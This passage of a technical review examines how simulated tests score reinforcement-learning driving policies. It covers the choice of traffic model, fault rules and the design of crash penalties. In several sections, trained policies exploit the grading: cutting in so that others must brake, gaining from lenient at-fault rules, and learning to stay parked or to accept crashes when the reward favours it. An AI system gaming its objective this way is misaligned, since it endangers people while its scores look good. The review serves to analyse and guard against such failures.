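where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1. Here γ was 0.99 and each step lasted a tenth of a second, so every second of delay reduced the value of arriving by about 10%. Arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99<sup>38</sup>, or 0.68, compared with 0.53 after 64 steps.

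This can make a considerable crash risk worthwhile. Suppose the slower drive never crashes and the faster one crashes with probability *p*, at about the time it would have arrived. The expected value of the faster drive is 0.68 × (1 − 2*p*), because a crash loses the reward of 1 and adds a penalty of 1. The two drives have equal value when *p* is about 11%, and below that, training favours the faster one. Human drivers want to arrive on time, but they don't usually treat each second of delay as losing a tenth of the trip's value.

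Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, describe the same incentive in earlier self-play work, where agents received a reward only on reaching their goal and then disappeared from the scene. They write that this encourages agents to accelerate unnaturally. Removing cars also reduces traffic, so the scenario gets easier as it goes on. A car that has left can't be in a collision, which is another incentive to finish early.

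### Driving further than the human did

If the simulator doesn't remove the car at its destination, an overly aggressive policy can make more progress than the human driver made in the recording in the same time. Sisask and colleagues tested their two self-play policies in Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic scenes, and compared them with Gigaflow. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the other cars.

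| Policy | Route progress (% of human's) | Collision rate (% of scenarios) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 146 | 0.43 | 99.16 |
| Transformer | 162 | 2.20 | 96.35 |
| Deep Sets | 207 | 4.32 | 93.61 |

The last two policies are named after the type of neural network they use. All three policies score above 93% on the overall measure devised for Gigaflow, although they progress 46% to 107% further than the human drivers. A reader who assumes that more progress is better would rank the least safe policy first and the safest last. Capping progress at 100% wouldn't help much, because all three would then get full marks for progress. The reciprocal used in *iPad* would penalize them, giving Gigaflow 0.68 and Deep Sets 0.48 if applied to these averages.

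The percentages overstate how much faster the policies drive. Sisask and colleagues also report a "total driven ratio", which is 107% for Gigaflow and 137% for Deep Sets. The gap probably comes from scenes where the human hardly moved. If a human covers 10 metres in one scene and 100 in another, and a policy covers 30 and 110, the policy's average progress is 205%, but its total distance is only 27% greater than the human's.

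Progress above 100% can be safe, for example if the human was slow to pull away and the policy started sooner. It also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Waymax* (2023), the paper that introduced the simulator, reported about 130% for a policy trained to imitate human drivers. A tester can check where the extra distance came from, especially whether the car exceeded the speed limit or took a gap that the human had left for someone else.

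### Near misses

An aggressive manoeuvre can narrowly avoid a collision. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated test track. In one scenario, a car in the next lane drifts into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of the ego vehicle. The researchers ran 36 versions of this scenario three times each, and Autoware passed because none of the 108 runs had a collision.

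The researchers also divided the smallest gap in each run by the gap at the start. They classified a run as aggressive if the result was below 0.2, meaning the gap had shrunk by more than 80%. This was true of 55 of the 108 runs (51%). In 31 runs, the front of the ego vehicle passed the rear of the drifting car, so the two were partly side by side. They avoided contact only because the drifting car hadn't moved far enough across.

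The label describes how close the cars came, and Autoware could have done little better in some of these runs. In 73 of the 108 runs, the gap was below 2 metres at the start. Autoware also reacted within 0.2 seconds every time. But it typically braked at only about 1.8 m/s², a quarter of the researchers' limit for a dry road. In 12 runs, its average braking was weaker than the researchers calculated was necessary to keep the gap from closing completely.

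The same software was extremely cautious when following a car that stayed in its lane. Its shortest headways at a steady speed ranged from 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, above the 3 seconds in driving manuals. A tester who averaged headway over a whole drive would probably call this policy timid and overlook its near-collisions. Labeling a policy as cautious or aggressive overall can therefore be wrong for particular situations.

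Near misses can also involve pedestrians. In the test's crosswalk scenario, Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs and usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path. But in six runs it drove through less than a second after the pedestrian left, a gap that traffic researchers treat as a serious conflict.

### Cutting in and forcing others to brake

When the ego vehicle cuts in, another driver may have to prevent the crash. Suppose it merges at 10 m/s, 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. During the other driver's one-second reaction, the gap shrinks to 3 metres. To avoid a collision, that driver must then brake at

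$$\frac{(15-10)^2}{2\times 3}\approx 4.2\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which is hard braking. If the driver manages it, the ego vehicle has no collision, loses no distance and quickly gets back to its desired speed. The braking appears only in the other car's data. If the simulated traffic always gives way in time, a policy can do this throughout a test without a collision.

An aggressive manoeuvre that ends in a crash may not count as an at-fault collision. *Human-like autonomy* counts a collision as at-fault only if the other vehicle is in front of the ego vehicle and the ego vehicle is moving towards it, so an ego vehicle that cuts in and is hit from behind is not at fault. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures in their Waymax test and found that in 11% of them, the ego vehicle had moved into another vehicle's lane and was then hit by that vehicle from the side or behind. In another 14%, the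 ego vehicle hit a car that had braked ahead of it or to its side.

Insisting on the right of way causes a similar problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* also ran Autoware through whole trips with some unusually aggressive traffic. When another car tried to push into a roundabout where Autoware had priority, Autoware didn't respond until the car was in its path, which led to several crashes. Under a rule based on priority, the other driver would be at fault each time, although Autoware could have prevented some of the crashes by slowing down a little earlier.

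To find out how much a policy relies on other drivers, a tester can record the hardest braking by the car behind after each merge or lane change. The tester can then report the number of times it exceeds a threshold such as 3 m/s² beside the collision rate. The tester should also rerun the scene without the ego vehicle, because the car behind might have braked anyway.

### When assertive driving is necessary

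A policy that never inconveniences other drivers may be unable to merge in heavy traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) measures how too little assertiveness hurts performance in 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and unprotected turns. A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Other drives score up to 100, depending on comfort and how well the vehicle keeps to its lane.

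A rule-based planner that considers 15 possible speeds and can't change lanes is overly conservative, and it scored 23.99 with IDM traffic. Adding a more assertive self-play policy, which takes over whenever all 15 options would lead to a collision, a departure from the road or no progress, raised the score to 48.49. The score also roughly doubled, from 20.60 to 41.66, when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, so the gain didn't depend on other cars giving way.

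Assertiveness was less useful in ordinary driving. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes with IDM traffic, the assertive policy alone scored 58.77, the conservative planner scored 63.67, and the combination scored 65.82. The score doesn't measure how hard other cars had to brake, so some of the improvement in the interactive scenes may have come from making other cars brake harder.

Merging too timidly can also force others to brake. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) notes that a car that joins a motorway early, while it is still slow, creates a larger speed difference and a higher risk of sudden braking. If the car that merged at 10 m/s had first accelerated to 15 m/s and then taken the same 8-metre gap, the driver behind wouldn't have had to brake, though the headway would still have been an uncomfortable half a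 second. However, a car that waits to merge at a higher speed needs a longer gap in time and is less likely to find one.

A good merge may involve testing whether another driver will make room. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated ego vehicle accelerates on the ramp to claim a space ahead of another car. In one run, that car's driver is aggressive and speeds up half a second later to close the gap, so the ego vehicle gives way and merges ahead of a more conservative driver further back. In a second run, the first driver is conservative, and the ego vehicle takes the original gap.

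A tester can run each merge twice, once with a driver who makes room and once with a driver who closes the gap. A policy that merges in the first run and backs off in the second is assertive, while one that pushes in both times is relying on the other driver to brake. The policy's response to the other driver matters more than its initial attempt to claim the gap, which is the same in both runs. Penalizing every attempt would therefore penalize good driving.

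The results should include failed merges as well as collisions, so that a policy can't score well by never trying to merge. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* reports both. The paper defines failure rate as the share of scenarios in which dense traffic keeps the ego vehicle from getting past the merge point. Its policy had no collisions or failures when the surrounding cars ran the same kind of policy or followed IDM.

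## How much of the score depends on the other simulated road users?

Whether a risky manoeuvre ends in a crash depends partly on how other drivers respond, and in a simulation the tester chooses those responses. The same policy can therefore have very different collision rates in different simulated traffic.

### One cut-in in four kinds of traffic

Suppose again that the ego vehicle merges at 10 m/s, 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. A human driver in the car behind who takes a second to react has to brake at about 4.2 m/s² to avoid a collision.

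In log replay, the car behind doesn't brake, because nobody merged in front of it in the recording. It hits the ego vehicle after 1.6 seconds unless the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.6 m/s² or more, so only the ego vehicle can prevent the crash. Log replay also causes collisions after gentle merges. If the ego vehicle merges 20 metres ahead at 12 m/s and holds that speed, a real driver behind it would only have to ease off the accelerator to avoid a crash, but the recorded car hits it 6.7 seconds later.

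With the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car behind does respond. The formula sets its acceleration from its speed *v*, its gap *s* to the car ahead and the speed Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap:

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\bigl(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\bigr),\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

On an empty road the last term in the brackets is close to zero, and the car accelerates at up to *a* until it reaches its desired speed *v*<sub>0</sub>. The exponent δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls near that speed. Behind another car, acceleration also depends on how the actual gap compares with a desired gap *s*\*. The desired gap combines a minimum distance *s*<sub>0</sub>, a time headway *T* and an allowance for closing speed that depends on a comfortable braking rate *b*. If the actual gap is much shorter than the desired one, the car brakes hard.

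Distelzweig and colleagues use a desired speed of 15 m/s, a minimum gap of 1 metre, a headway of 1.5 seconds, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s² and δ = 4. With these values, the desired gap for the car behind the cut-in is 50 metres and the actual gap is 8, so the formula gives braking of 39 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity and more than any road car can achieve. Even if the simulator limits braking to 2 m/s², the car slows to the ego vehicle's speed with 1.75 metres to spare, because the formula has no reaction time. IDM traffic can therefore hide a cut-in that would force a human driver to brake hard.

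In self-play, a copy of the ego vehicle's policy drives the car behind. If the policy has learned to cut in closely, it has probably also learned to brake when another car cuts in. The merge succeeds, but the test doesn't show whether a driver with other habits would have made room.

A varied set of learned agents can include some that brake and some that close the gap, so the collision rate depends on the mix. The agents also make mistakes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the two leading entries to a 2024 traffic-simulation challenge, simulated vehicles collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%. The human drivers in the recordings rarely or never did either. If a tested policy crashes in 1% of scenarios, traffic this unreliable could easily obscure the policy's errors.

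| Traffic | Who can prevent the crash | Errors it can hide | Errors it can invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Only the ego vehicle | Standoffs, and failures to handle drivers who react badly | Crashes that a normal driver would avoid by slowing |
| IDM | The ego vehicle, or the car behind by braking | Merges too close for human reactions | Side impacts, because the formula can't steer |
| Self-play | Both, using the same learned habits | Reliance on those habits | Standoffs that a human driver would resolve |
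| Varied learned agents | Both, depending on the driver | Failures with behaviour missing from the training data | Crashes caused by the traffic model's mistakes |

The simulated traffic also determines whether other cars cut in on the ego vehicle. IDM cars that follow the centre of their lane never cut in. A replayed car cuts in at the recorded time and place, so it misses an ego vehicle that is behind its recorded position and may drive into the side of one that is ahead of its recorded position.

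One of Rong and colleagues' scripted tests was a cut-in. A car had to start in the lane next to the ego vehicle, pass within a metre of it while changing lanes, and finish 0.5 to 10 metres ahead of it. ProSim, a learned traffic model, completed one of these three stages on average, no better than a fixed script.

### The same planners in different traffic

nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities, lets testers change the traffic while keeping the scenes and scoring the same. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes three options: log replay, IDM cars that follow lane centres, and SMART, a neural network trained on human driving that predicts each vehicle's next movement from those of the vehicles around it.

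*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its policy among reactive cars but tests it in log replay. It argues that scores in reactive traffic would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the policy's performance, whereas log replay is reproducible. Log replay removes that source of error but adds another, because its cars don't respond when the ego vehicle drives differently from the recorded driver.

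The choice of traffic can change how far apart two planners appear. *MDG* (2025) reports scores out of 100 on Val14, a widely used set of nuPlan scenes. Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving, scored 89.87 with log replay and 82.80 with IDM cars. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that considers 15 possible paths, scored 92.84 with log replay and 92.12 with IDM cars, so its lead grew from about three points to about nine.

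Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars that interact most with the ego vehicle with learned ones and left the remaining cars in log replay. On a set of difficult scenes, the ranking of the same two planners reversed:

| Ego vehicle | Among IDM cars | Among learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |

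On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead in both kinds of traffic, but the recorded human drive's score rose from 75.86 among IDM cars to 94.25 in traffic with learned cars. The human drive is a useful check because it is identical in both tests. It can't respond when an IDM car does something the recorded car didn't, so much of its low score among IDM cars probably reflects this mismatch. In the other test, the learned cars behave more like the recorded ones, and the remaining cars repeat the recording exactly.

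Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from the simplicity of IDM traffic and that learned traffic is fairer. Their learned cars did reproduce the spread of near misses in real traffic more closely than IDM cars did. But Diffusion Planner and the learned cars both imitate recorded human driving, so Diffusion Planner may also benefit from meeting cars with similar habits. The experiment can't separate this effect from any advantage that rule-based planners may get from IDM traffic.

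### BehaviorBench

Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners more systematically in BehaviorBench, the benchmark they released in May 2026. It has 1,000 randomly chosen scenes and 1,000 interactive ones from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They chose the interactive scenes using a formula whose inputs include how many vehicles cross the ego vehicle's path and how long the ego vehicle spends less than three seconds from a collision.

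In each scene, one planner drives the ego vehicle and one of eight traffic types controls the other vehicles. Four of the types are log replay, IDM, SMART and PPO. PPO is a self-play policy named after its training algorithm, proximal policy optimization. A second self-play network takes its reward weights as an input, so it can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and each style counts as one type. The eighth type mixes these three styles. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements.

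Testing the PPO planner among all eight types shows how much its results depend on the company. These are its results on the interactive scenes:

| Surrounding traffic | Score | Reached goal (%) | At-fault collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (same policy) | 59.53 | 96.9 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive | 58.44 | 96.2 | 0.9 |
| Normal | 54.05 | 88.8 | 3.4 |
| Mixed styles | 51.46 | 86.8 | 3.1 |
| SMART | 48.50 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
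| IDM | 46.69 | 80.2 | 4.0 |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 76.0 | 5.9 |
| Log replay | 38.81 | 63.7 | 21.2 |

The planner has one at-fault collision in 200 scenes when the other cars are copies of itself, and a tester who used only self-play would report that figure. It has eight times as many at-fault collisions among IDM cars and 42 times as many in log replay.

Some of the difference arises because PPO traffic is easier for all the planners. The other three basic planners also scored five to six points more among PPO cars than among IDM cars, possibly because the simulator removes vehicles when they reach their goals, so fast traffic clears the scene sooner. That could also explain why aggressive traffic caused the PPO planner less trouble than cautious traffic did.

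Tests during training give better evidence that the planner had adapted to other PPO cars. Over 100 billion simulated steps of self-play, its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero among PPO cars, but was about ten times higher among IDM cars and showed no steady improvement. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest training among more varied drivers, as Gigaflow did by giving each car different reward weights.

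The planner got its best result in PPO traffic, which was among the least realistic. On a realism scale where recorded human driving scores 0.80 in the interactive scenes, SMART scored 0.74, IDM 0.67 and PPO 0.64.

The planners' ranking was more stable than their scores. Of the four basic planners, PPO came first in the interactive scenes and PDM came first in the random scenes, whatever the traffic type. But the size of the lead varied widely. In the interactive scenes, PPO beat the SMART planner by 26 points when PPO also drove the other cars, and by one point in log replay, where SMART, which imitates human drivers, had its best result.

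A later policy's score also depends on the surrounding traffic. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took a self-play policy, returned to points shortly before its failures, retried them in other driving styles and trained the policy on the successful retries. Its average score on the interactive scenes rose from 58.53 to 66.61. But the improved policy scored 76.44 among aggressive drivers and 56.65 among cautious ones, a difference more than twice as large as the gain from the extra training.

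### When lane-following is nearly enough

Reactive traffic doesn't make a test demanding if the scenes require little interaction. On Val14 with IDM traffic, Distelzweig and colleagues report a score of 92.13 for PDM. PDM assumes that every other vehicle will keep a constant velocity and checks its 15 possible paths for collisions, progress and comfort. It can't change lanes or negotiate with another driver, yet it beat Diffusion Planner by nine points and the PPO planner by 25.

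On interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed situations that require more interaction, PDM's score fell to 41.68. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that Val14 barely measures a planner's ability to deal with other drivers. IDM's predictability may be part of the reason, but PDM scored just as well on Val14 in log replay, so the choice of scenes seems to matter more. A high score on Val14 is evidence of competent routine driving, but only weak evidence that a planner can merge into a busy lane.

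### Who gives way at a stop line

Self-play can produce drivers that avoid each other without following the rules of the road. Sisask and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with the policy they had trained on a map of Tartu. They set up 63 conflicts in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another came from a side road with a stop line. The policy controlled both cars, which started in positions where they would collide if neither changed speed.

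None of the 63 runs had a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road wrongly yielded to the car on the side road. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the yielding changed in only one case. In that case the side-road car began to give way, as it should have done when the line was visible.

The reward didn't penalize crossing a line without yielding, so the policy had no reason to learn what the lines meant. It had learned to work out who goes first in some other way, perhaps from the cars' speeds and positions. That works when both drivers use the same method. But a human on the main road expects the other car to wait, and may not be ready to brake when it pulls out.

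The team's tests in CARLA suggest that this danger is real. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by the same policy among CARLA's own cars. In most, the policy had no other vehicle to give way to, but in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A self-play test should therefore record which car had priority and which went first, as well as whether they collided.

### Gigaflow's audit of its own collisions

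Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their Gigaflow policy among copies of itself, where it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, and also in traffic from benchmarks built by others. They examined every collision in two of those benchmarks and published the videos.

In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The team judged nine unavoidable because of invalid starting positions or sensor noise, such as a vehicle suddenly appearing inside the ego vehicle's outline. In four others, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the ego vehicle while it was stopped or taking evasive action. The last two happened because other vehicles ran red lights.

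In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios:

| Cause, according to the team | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the ego vehicle | 55.6% | 104 |
| Scene began with a collision already under way, usually with a pedestrian | 41.7% | 78 |
| At fault and avoidable | 2.7% | 5 |

The IDM formula controls only a car's speed, so the simulator determines its path. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre of their lane, but in Waymax they follow the path that the recorded driver took. If that driver changed lanes, the IDM car changes lanes at the same place, even if the ego vehicle is now beside it.

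Excluding the collisions that the team blamed on the test lowers the rate from one in 236 scenarios to about one in 8,800. Such a large correction calls for some caution, because the team that decided which collisions the policy could have avoided also built the policy. The team notes that other factors contributed even to the five at-fault collisions. In one, the ego vehicle was trying to escape an IDM car approaching fast from behind.

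Independent figures from Sisask and colleagues support the general conclusion. They list a collision rate of 0.61% for the recorded human drives on the same benchmark, higher than Gigaflow's 0.43%. They also reviewed 56 failures of their own policies, and 20% involved vehicles that appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle. Still, both of their policies collided more than three times as often as the recorded humans, so defects in the test can't explain most of those collisions.

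An auditor could check the claim that a collision was "unavoidable" by restarting the scene a few seconds before impact and searching for a combination of steering and braking that prevents the crash. If the search finds one, the policy could in principle have avoided the collision, whoever caused it.

### Fault rules

Reviewing every collision by hand takes time, so benchmarks use automatic rules to decide which ones count against the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a stopped vehicle, hits something in front of it, or hits a vehicle in an adjacent lane while changing lanes. It isn't at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stopped.

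NAVSIM uses similar rules. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, explain that the benchmark needs them because its traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) sets out the checks in order:

1. If the ego vehicle is moving at 0.05 m/s or less, it isn't at fault.
2. If the other road user is moving at 0.05 m/s or less, the ego vehicle is at fault.
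3. If the other road user's centre is more than 150° from the ego vehicle's heading, measured from the rear axle, the impact counts as coming from behind and the ego vehicle isn't at fault.
4. If the ego vehicle's front edge touches the other road user, the ego vehicle is at fault.

NAVSIM counts the remaining side impacts as the ego vehicle's fault if the ego vehicle is in an intersection or across more than one lane. The collision score is 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 for one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 if there is no at-fault collision.

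The at-fault rules exclude many of the artificial crashes that log replay produces. The ego vehicle isn't at fault if it slows for a hazard and the recorded car behind drives into it, or if it has stopped and a replayed pedestrian walks into it. But it is still at fault if its front hits a recorded car that crosses its path without yielding, even where a real driver in that car would have yielded. Such crashes may account for some of the PPO planner's 21.2% at-fault rate in log replay.

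The rules can also excuse bad driving. In the 8-metre cut-in, the car behind hits the ego vehicle's rear, so the ego vehicle isn't counted as at fault. This may be true even if it is still crossing the lane marking. If the other car's centre is 3.3 metres behind the ego vehicle's rear axle at impact, the 150° rule covers a sideways offset of up to 1.9 metres, about the width of a car. This check comes before the one for side impacts, so it doesn't matter that the ego vehicle is across two lanes.

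Under the first check, a policy is also not at fault if it stops in a bad place, such as halfway across a junction, and another car hits it. Sudden braking has the same advantage, as in the AlpaSim competition entry whose emergency brake reduced at-fault collisions but led to more impacts from behind.

Some benchmarks have made the rules for assigning fault stricter. *ReactBench-AD* counts a moving ego vehicle as at fault for side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, and doesn't excuse it from a rear impact if it was reversing. BehaviorBench can count the ego vehicle as at fault for a rear impact if it was changing lanes, but still excuses an ego vehicle that finishes a tight cut-in half a second before the crash.

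A score that counts only at-fault collisions can leave out more than half of the drives that end in a crash. Before its extra training, the policy in *CounterPlay* had at-fault collisions in 3.8% of its interactive drives and collisions that weren't its fault in another 4.5%. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, which compares policies trained with and without human data, uses NAVSIM's criteria to filter out collisions in which an inattentive driver hit the ego vehicle from behind or from the side. It also measures the rate of all collisions with other vehicles, so readers can compare the two rates.

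A near-miss measure doesn't help if it has the same exemptions. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NAVSIM projects the ego vehicle's path forward to look for imminent collisions, then applies the same fault rules to them. A car closing fast from behind after a cut-in therefore doesn't lower the near-miss part of the score.

On real roads, it is often reasonable to excuse a car for being hit from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 16 rear-end collisions involving Waymo's automated cars, two of them simulated. In all but one, another vehicle struck the Waymo car. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo car had stopped or was slowing gradually for a traffic signal or the traffic ahead, so its driving would be hard to blame. The other collisions need a closer look at what the Waymo car did just before the impact.

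A tester can rerun each excused rear impact with a following driver who reacts after a second and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². In the gentle merge, that driver is 20 metres back and would easily avoid the crash, so the original collision was an artifact of log replay. In the 8-metre cut-in, the driver would have to brake at 4.2 m/s² to avoid the ego vehicle and would therefore hit it, so the tester should count that collision against the policy.

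## What happens when a policy is trained on the same quantities that grade it?

Reinforcement learning often trains a policy on nearly the same quantities that testers later use to grade it. A simple driving reward adds something for progress at each time step *k*, subtracts something for missing the desired speed, and subtracts a penalty for a collision:

$$r_k = w_d\,\Delta d_k - w_v\,|v_k-v^*_k| - w_c\,c_k.$$

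Here Δ*d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance covered in the step, *c<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise, and the weights *w* set how much each term counts. Over an episode of *K* steps, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_k r_k = w_d\,d - w_v K\,\bar{e} - w_c\,c,$$

where *d* is the distance driven, *ē* the average absolute speed deviation and *c* the number of collisions. Training on this reward maximizes a weighted sum of the three test results.

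Published rewards have more terms but often keep this core. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives deviation from the target speed a weight of 1.75 and sets penalties of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and at least 5 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) rewards speed and progress, adds 25 for arriving, and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The review by Delavari and colleagues also lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

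### Why an optimised score is weaker evidence

Among human drivers, a low collision rate usually indicates careful driving. But training favours any behaviour that raises the total reward, and a policy can also avoid collisions by staying parked or relying on other cars to brake. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

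One review of 19 papers distinguishes outcomes that people care about, such as avoiding a crash, from behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in lane. Thirteen of the papers clearly rewarded behaviour of the second kind. One penalized every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A fixed desired speed, such as 15 m/s, has the same weakness, because passengers want to arrive in reasonable time and it is sometimes the wrong speed for that.

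Choosing the best of several policies also makes its score less reliable, even if none of them exploits the simulator. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each have a true crash rate of 5%, tests each on 100 episodes and publishes the best result. There is a 53% chance that the published crash rate will be 1% or less. Retesting the chosen policy on new episodes removes this error, but it doesn't help if the policy has learned to exploit the simulator, since the same exploit will work in the new episodes.

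Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, show how an overall score can rise without a fall in at-fault collisions. They trained a policy for nuPlan, then trained another with a reward matched to nuPlan's own scoring formula and twice as much data. These are the results in log replay, where higher is better:

| | Original reward | Reward matched to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 91.25 | 93.87 |
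| Comfort | 89.09 | 97.14 |
| Progress | 94.44 | 96.14 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 97.36 | 97.23 |

Scores on two other safety measures did improve, from 92.04 to 93.47 for staying clear of imminent collisions and from 99.28 to 100 for staying on the drivable area. The matched policy also scored slightly higher than the recorded human drive replayed through nuPlan's standard controller (93.53), although the human drive did better on collisions (98.79). Jaeger and colleagues recommend this reward only for maximizing the nuPlan score. In preliminary experiments, it made driving in CARLA worse.

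### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues' 2023 journal study is now mainly of historical interest, but its tests still work on any reward function. The researchers studied 10 of the 19 papers closely. Only one fully described its reward, discounting, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they got the missing details from the other papers' authors.

Knox and colleagues examined ten reward functions. For the nine that allowed it, they compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. The crashing car earned more under seven of them. One of the seven was the reward for a roundabout policy that Jianyu Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019. It gave up to 5 points per tenth of a second for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so about 0.2 seconds of driving could make up for a crash.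 Knox and colleagues estimated that the drive ending in a crash earned about 600 points and the parked car lost 50.

For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice: once per 0.11 km for one and once per 1.02 km for the other. They roughly estimate that a drunk 16–17-year-old American driver crashes about once per 2,000 km, which is about 2,000 times better than the stricter of these rates. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that driver's. One of the nine was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by road standards.

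### The indifference calculation

The calculation finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip. It either completes the trip, earning 100, or crashes halfway, earning 50 minus a penalty *P*. A parked car earns 0. If *p* is the probability of completing the trip, the two choices are equal when

$$100p+(1-p)(50-P)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{P-50}{100}.$$

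The ratio on the left is the number of completed trips for every crash. Each completed trip is 10 km long, and the trip that ends in a crash adds 5 km, so

$$\text{km per crash}=10\times\frac{P-50}{100}+5=\frac{P}{10}.$$

The length of the trip has dropped out. The break-even distance is simply the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre.

| Crash penalty | Driving beats parking if the car crashes less than once per | For comparison |
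|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 km | |
| 20,000 | 2,000 km | Knox and colleagues' drunk teenager |
| 248,000 | 24,800 km | Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 km | |
| 8,290,000 | 829,000 km | US police-reported crashes |

Even with a crash penalty of 100 and a reward of 10 per kilometre, driving earns more than staying parked unless at least two trips in three end in a crash. If the penalty is below 50, a trip that is certain to end in a crash halfway still earns more than staying parked, as in the seven rewards above.

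Under some recent rewards, too, a car that crashes can earn more than one that stays parked. Cornelisse and colleagues give 1 point for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for a collision, and the car can keep driving after a crash. A car that collides once and still arrives therefore earns 0.25. The original *CaRL* reward in CARLA gives 100 points for a full route, and a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the drive, so a car that crashes halfway earns 49, compared with 0 for a parked car.

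A trained policy can crash much less often than once per break-even distance. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. At 10 m/s that is 5 points per kilometre, while their largest penalty for a collision at that speed is 2 points. Leaving out the smaller reward terms, driving therefore earns more than parking as long as the policy crashes less than once per 0.4 km. Yet their Transformer policy hit another vehicle only about once per 50 km on the routes of CARLA's first leaderboard.

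The policy can probably avoid most collisions while giving up little reward, so a small penalty is enough to make avoiding them worthwhile. The size of the penalty matters more when driving safely takes time. If this policy waits five seconds for a safer gap, it loses about one waypoint, or 0.25 points. With a collision penalty of 2, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 12 percentage points, or somewhat less because a crash also ends the drive. A human driver would wait for a far smaller reduction in risk.

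### Policies that learn not to move

With a much larger crash penalty, the obvious remedy, a policy may learn not to drive at all. If a policy early in training earns 10 points per kilometre and crashes once per kilometre, driving lowers its score whenever the penalty is above 10. With a penalty of 1,000,000, it would learn to stay parked long before it learned to steer, and would then get no practice at driving.

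Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest two ways around it. The designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves. In the example, a policy that has reached one crash per 1,000 km still gains by driving as long as the penalty is below 10,000. The penalty keeps rising until it reflects the risk people would accept on a real road. Knox and colleagues left testing this in practice to later research.

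A policy can also learn to stay still even without a large crash penalty. Jaeger and colleagues point to the reward in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), by Lu and colleagues, which penalized collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress. Staying parked is the best strategy under that reward if other cars react to the parked car. The policy learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because other cars in log replay don't react and run into a stationary one.

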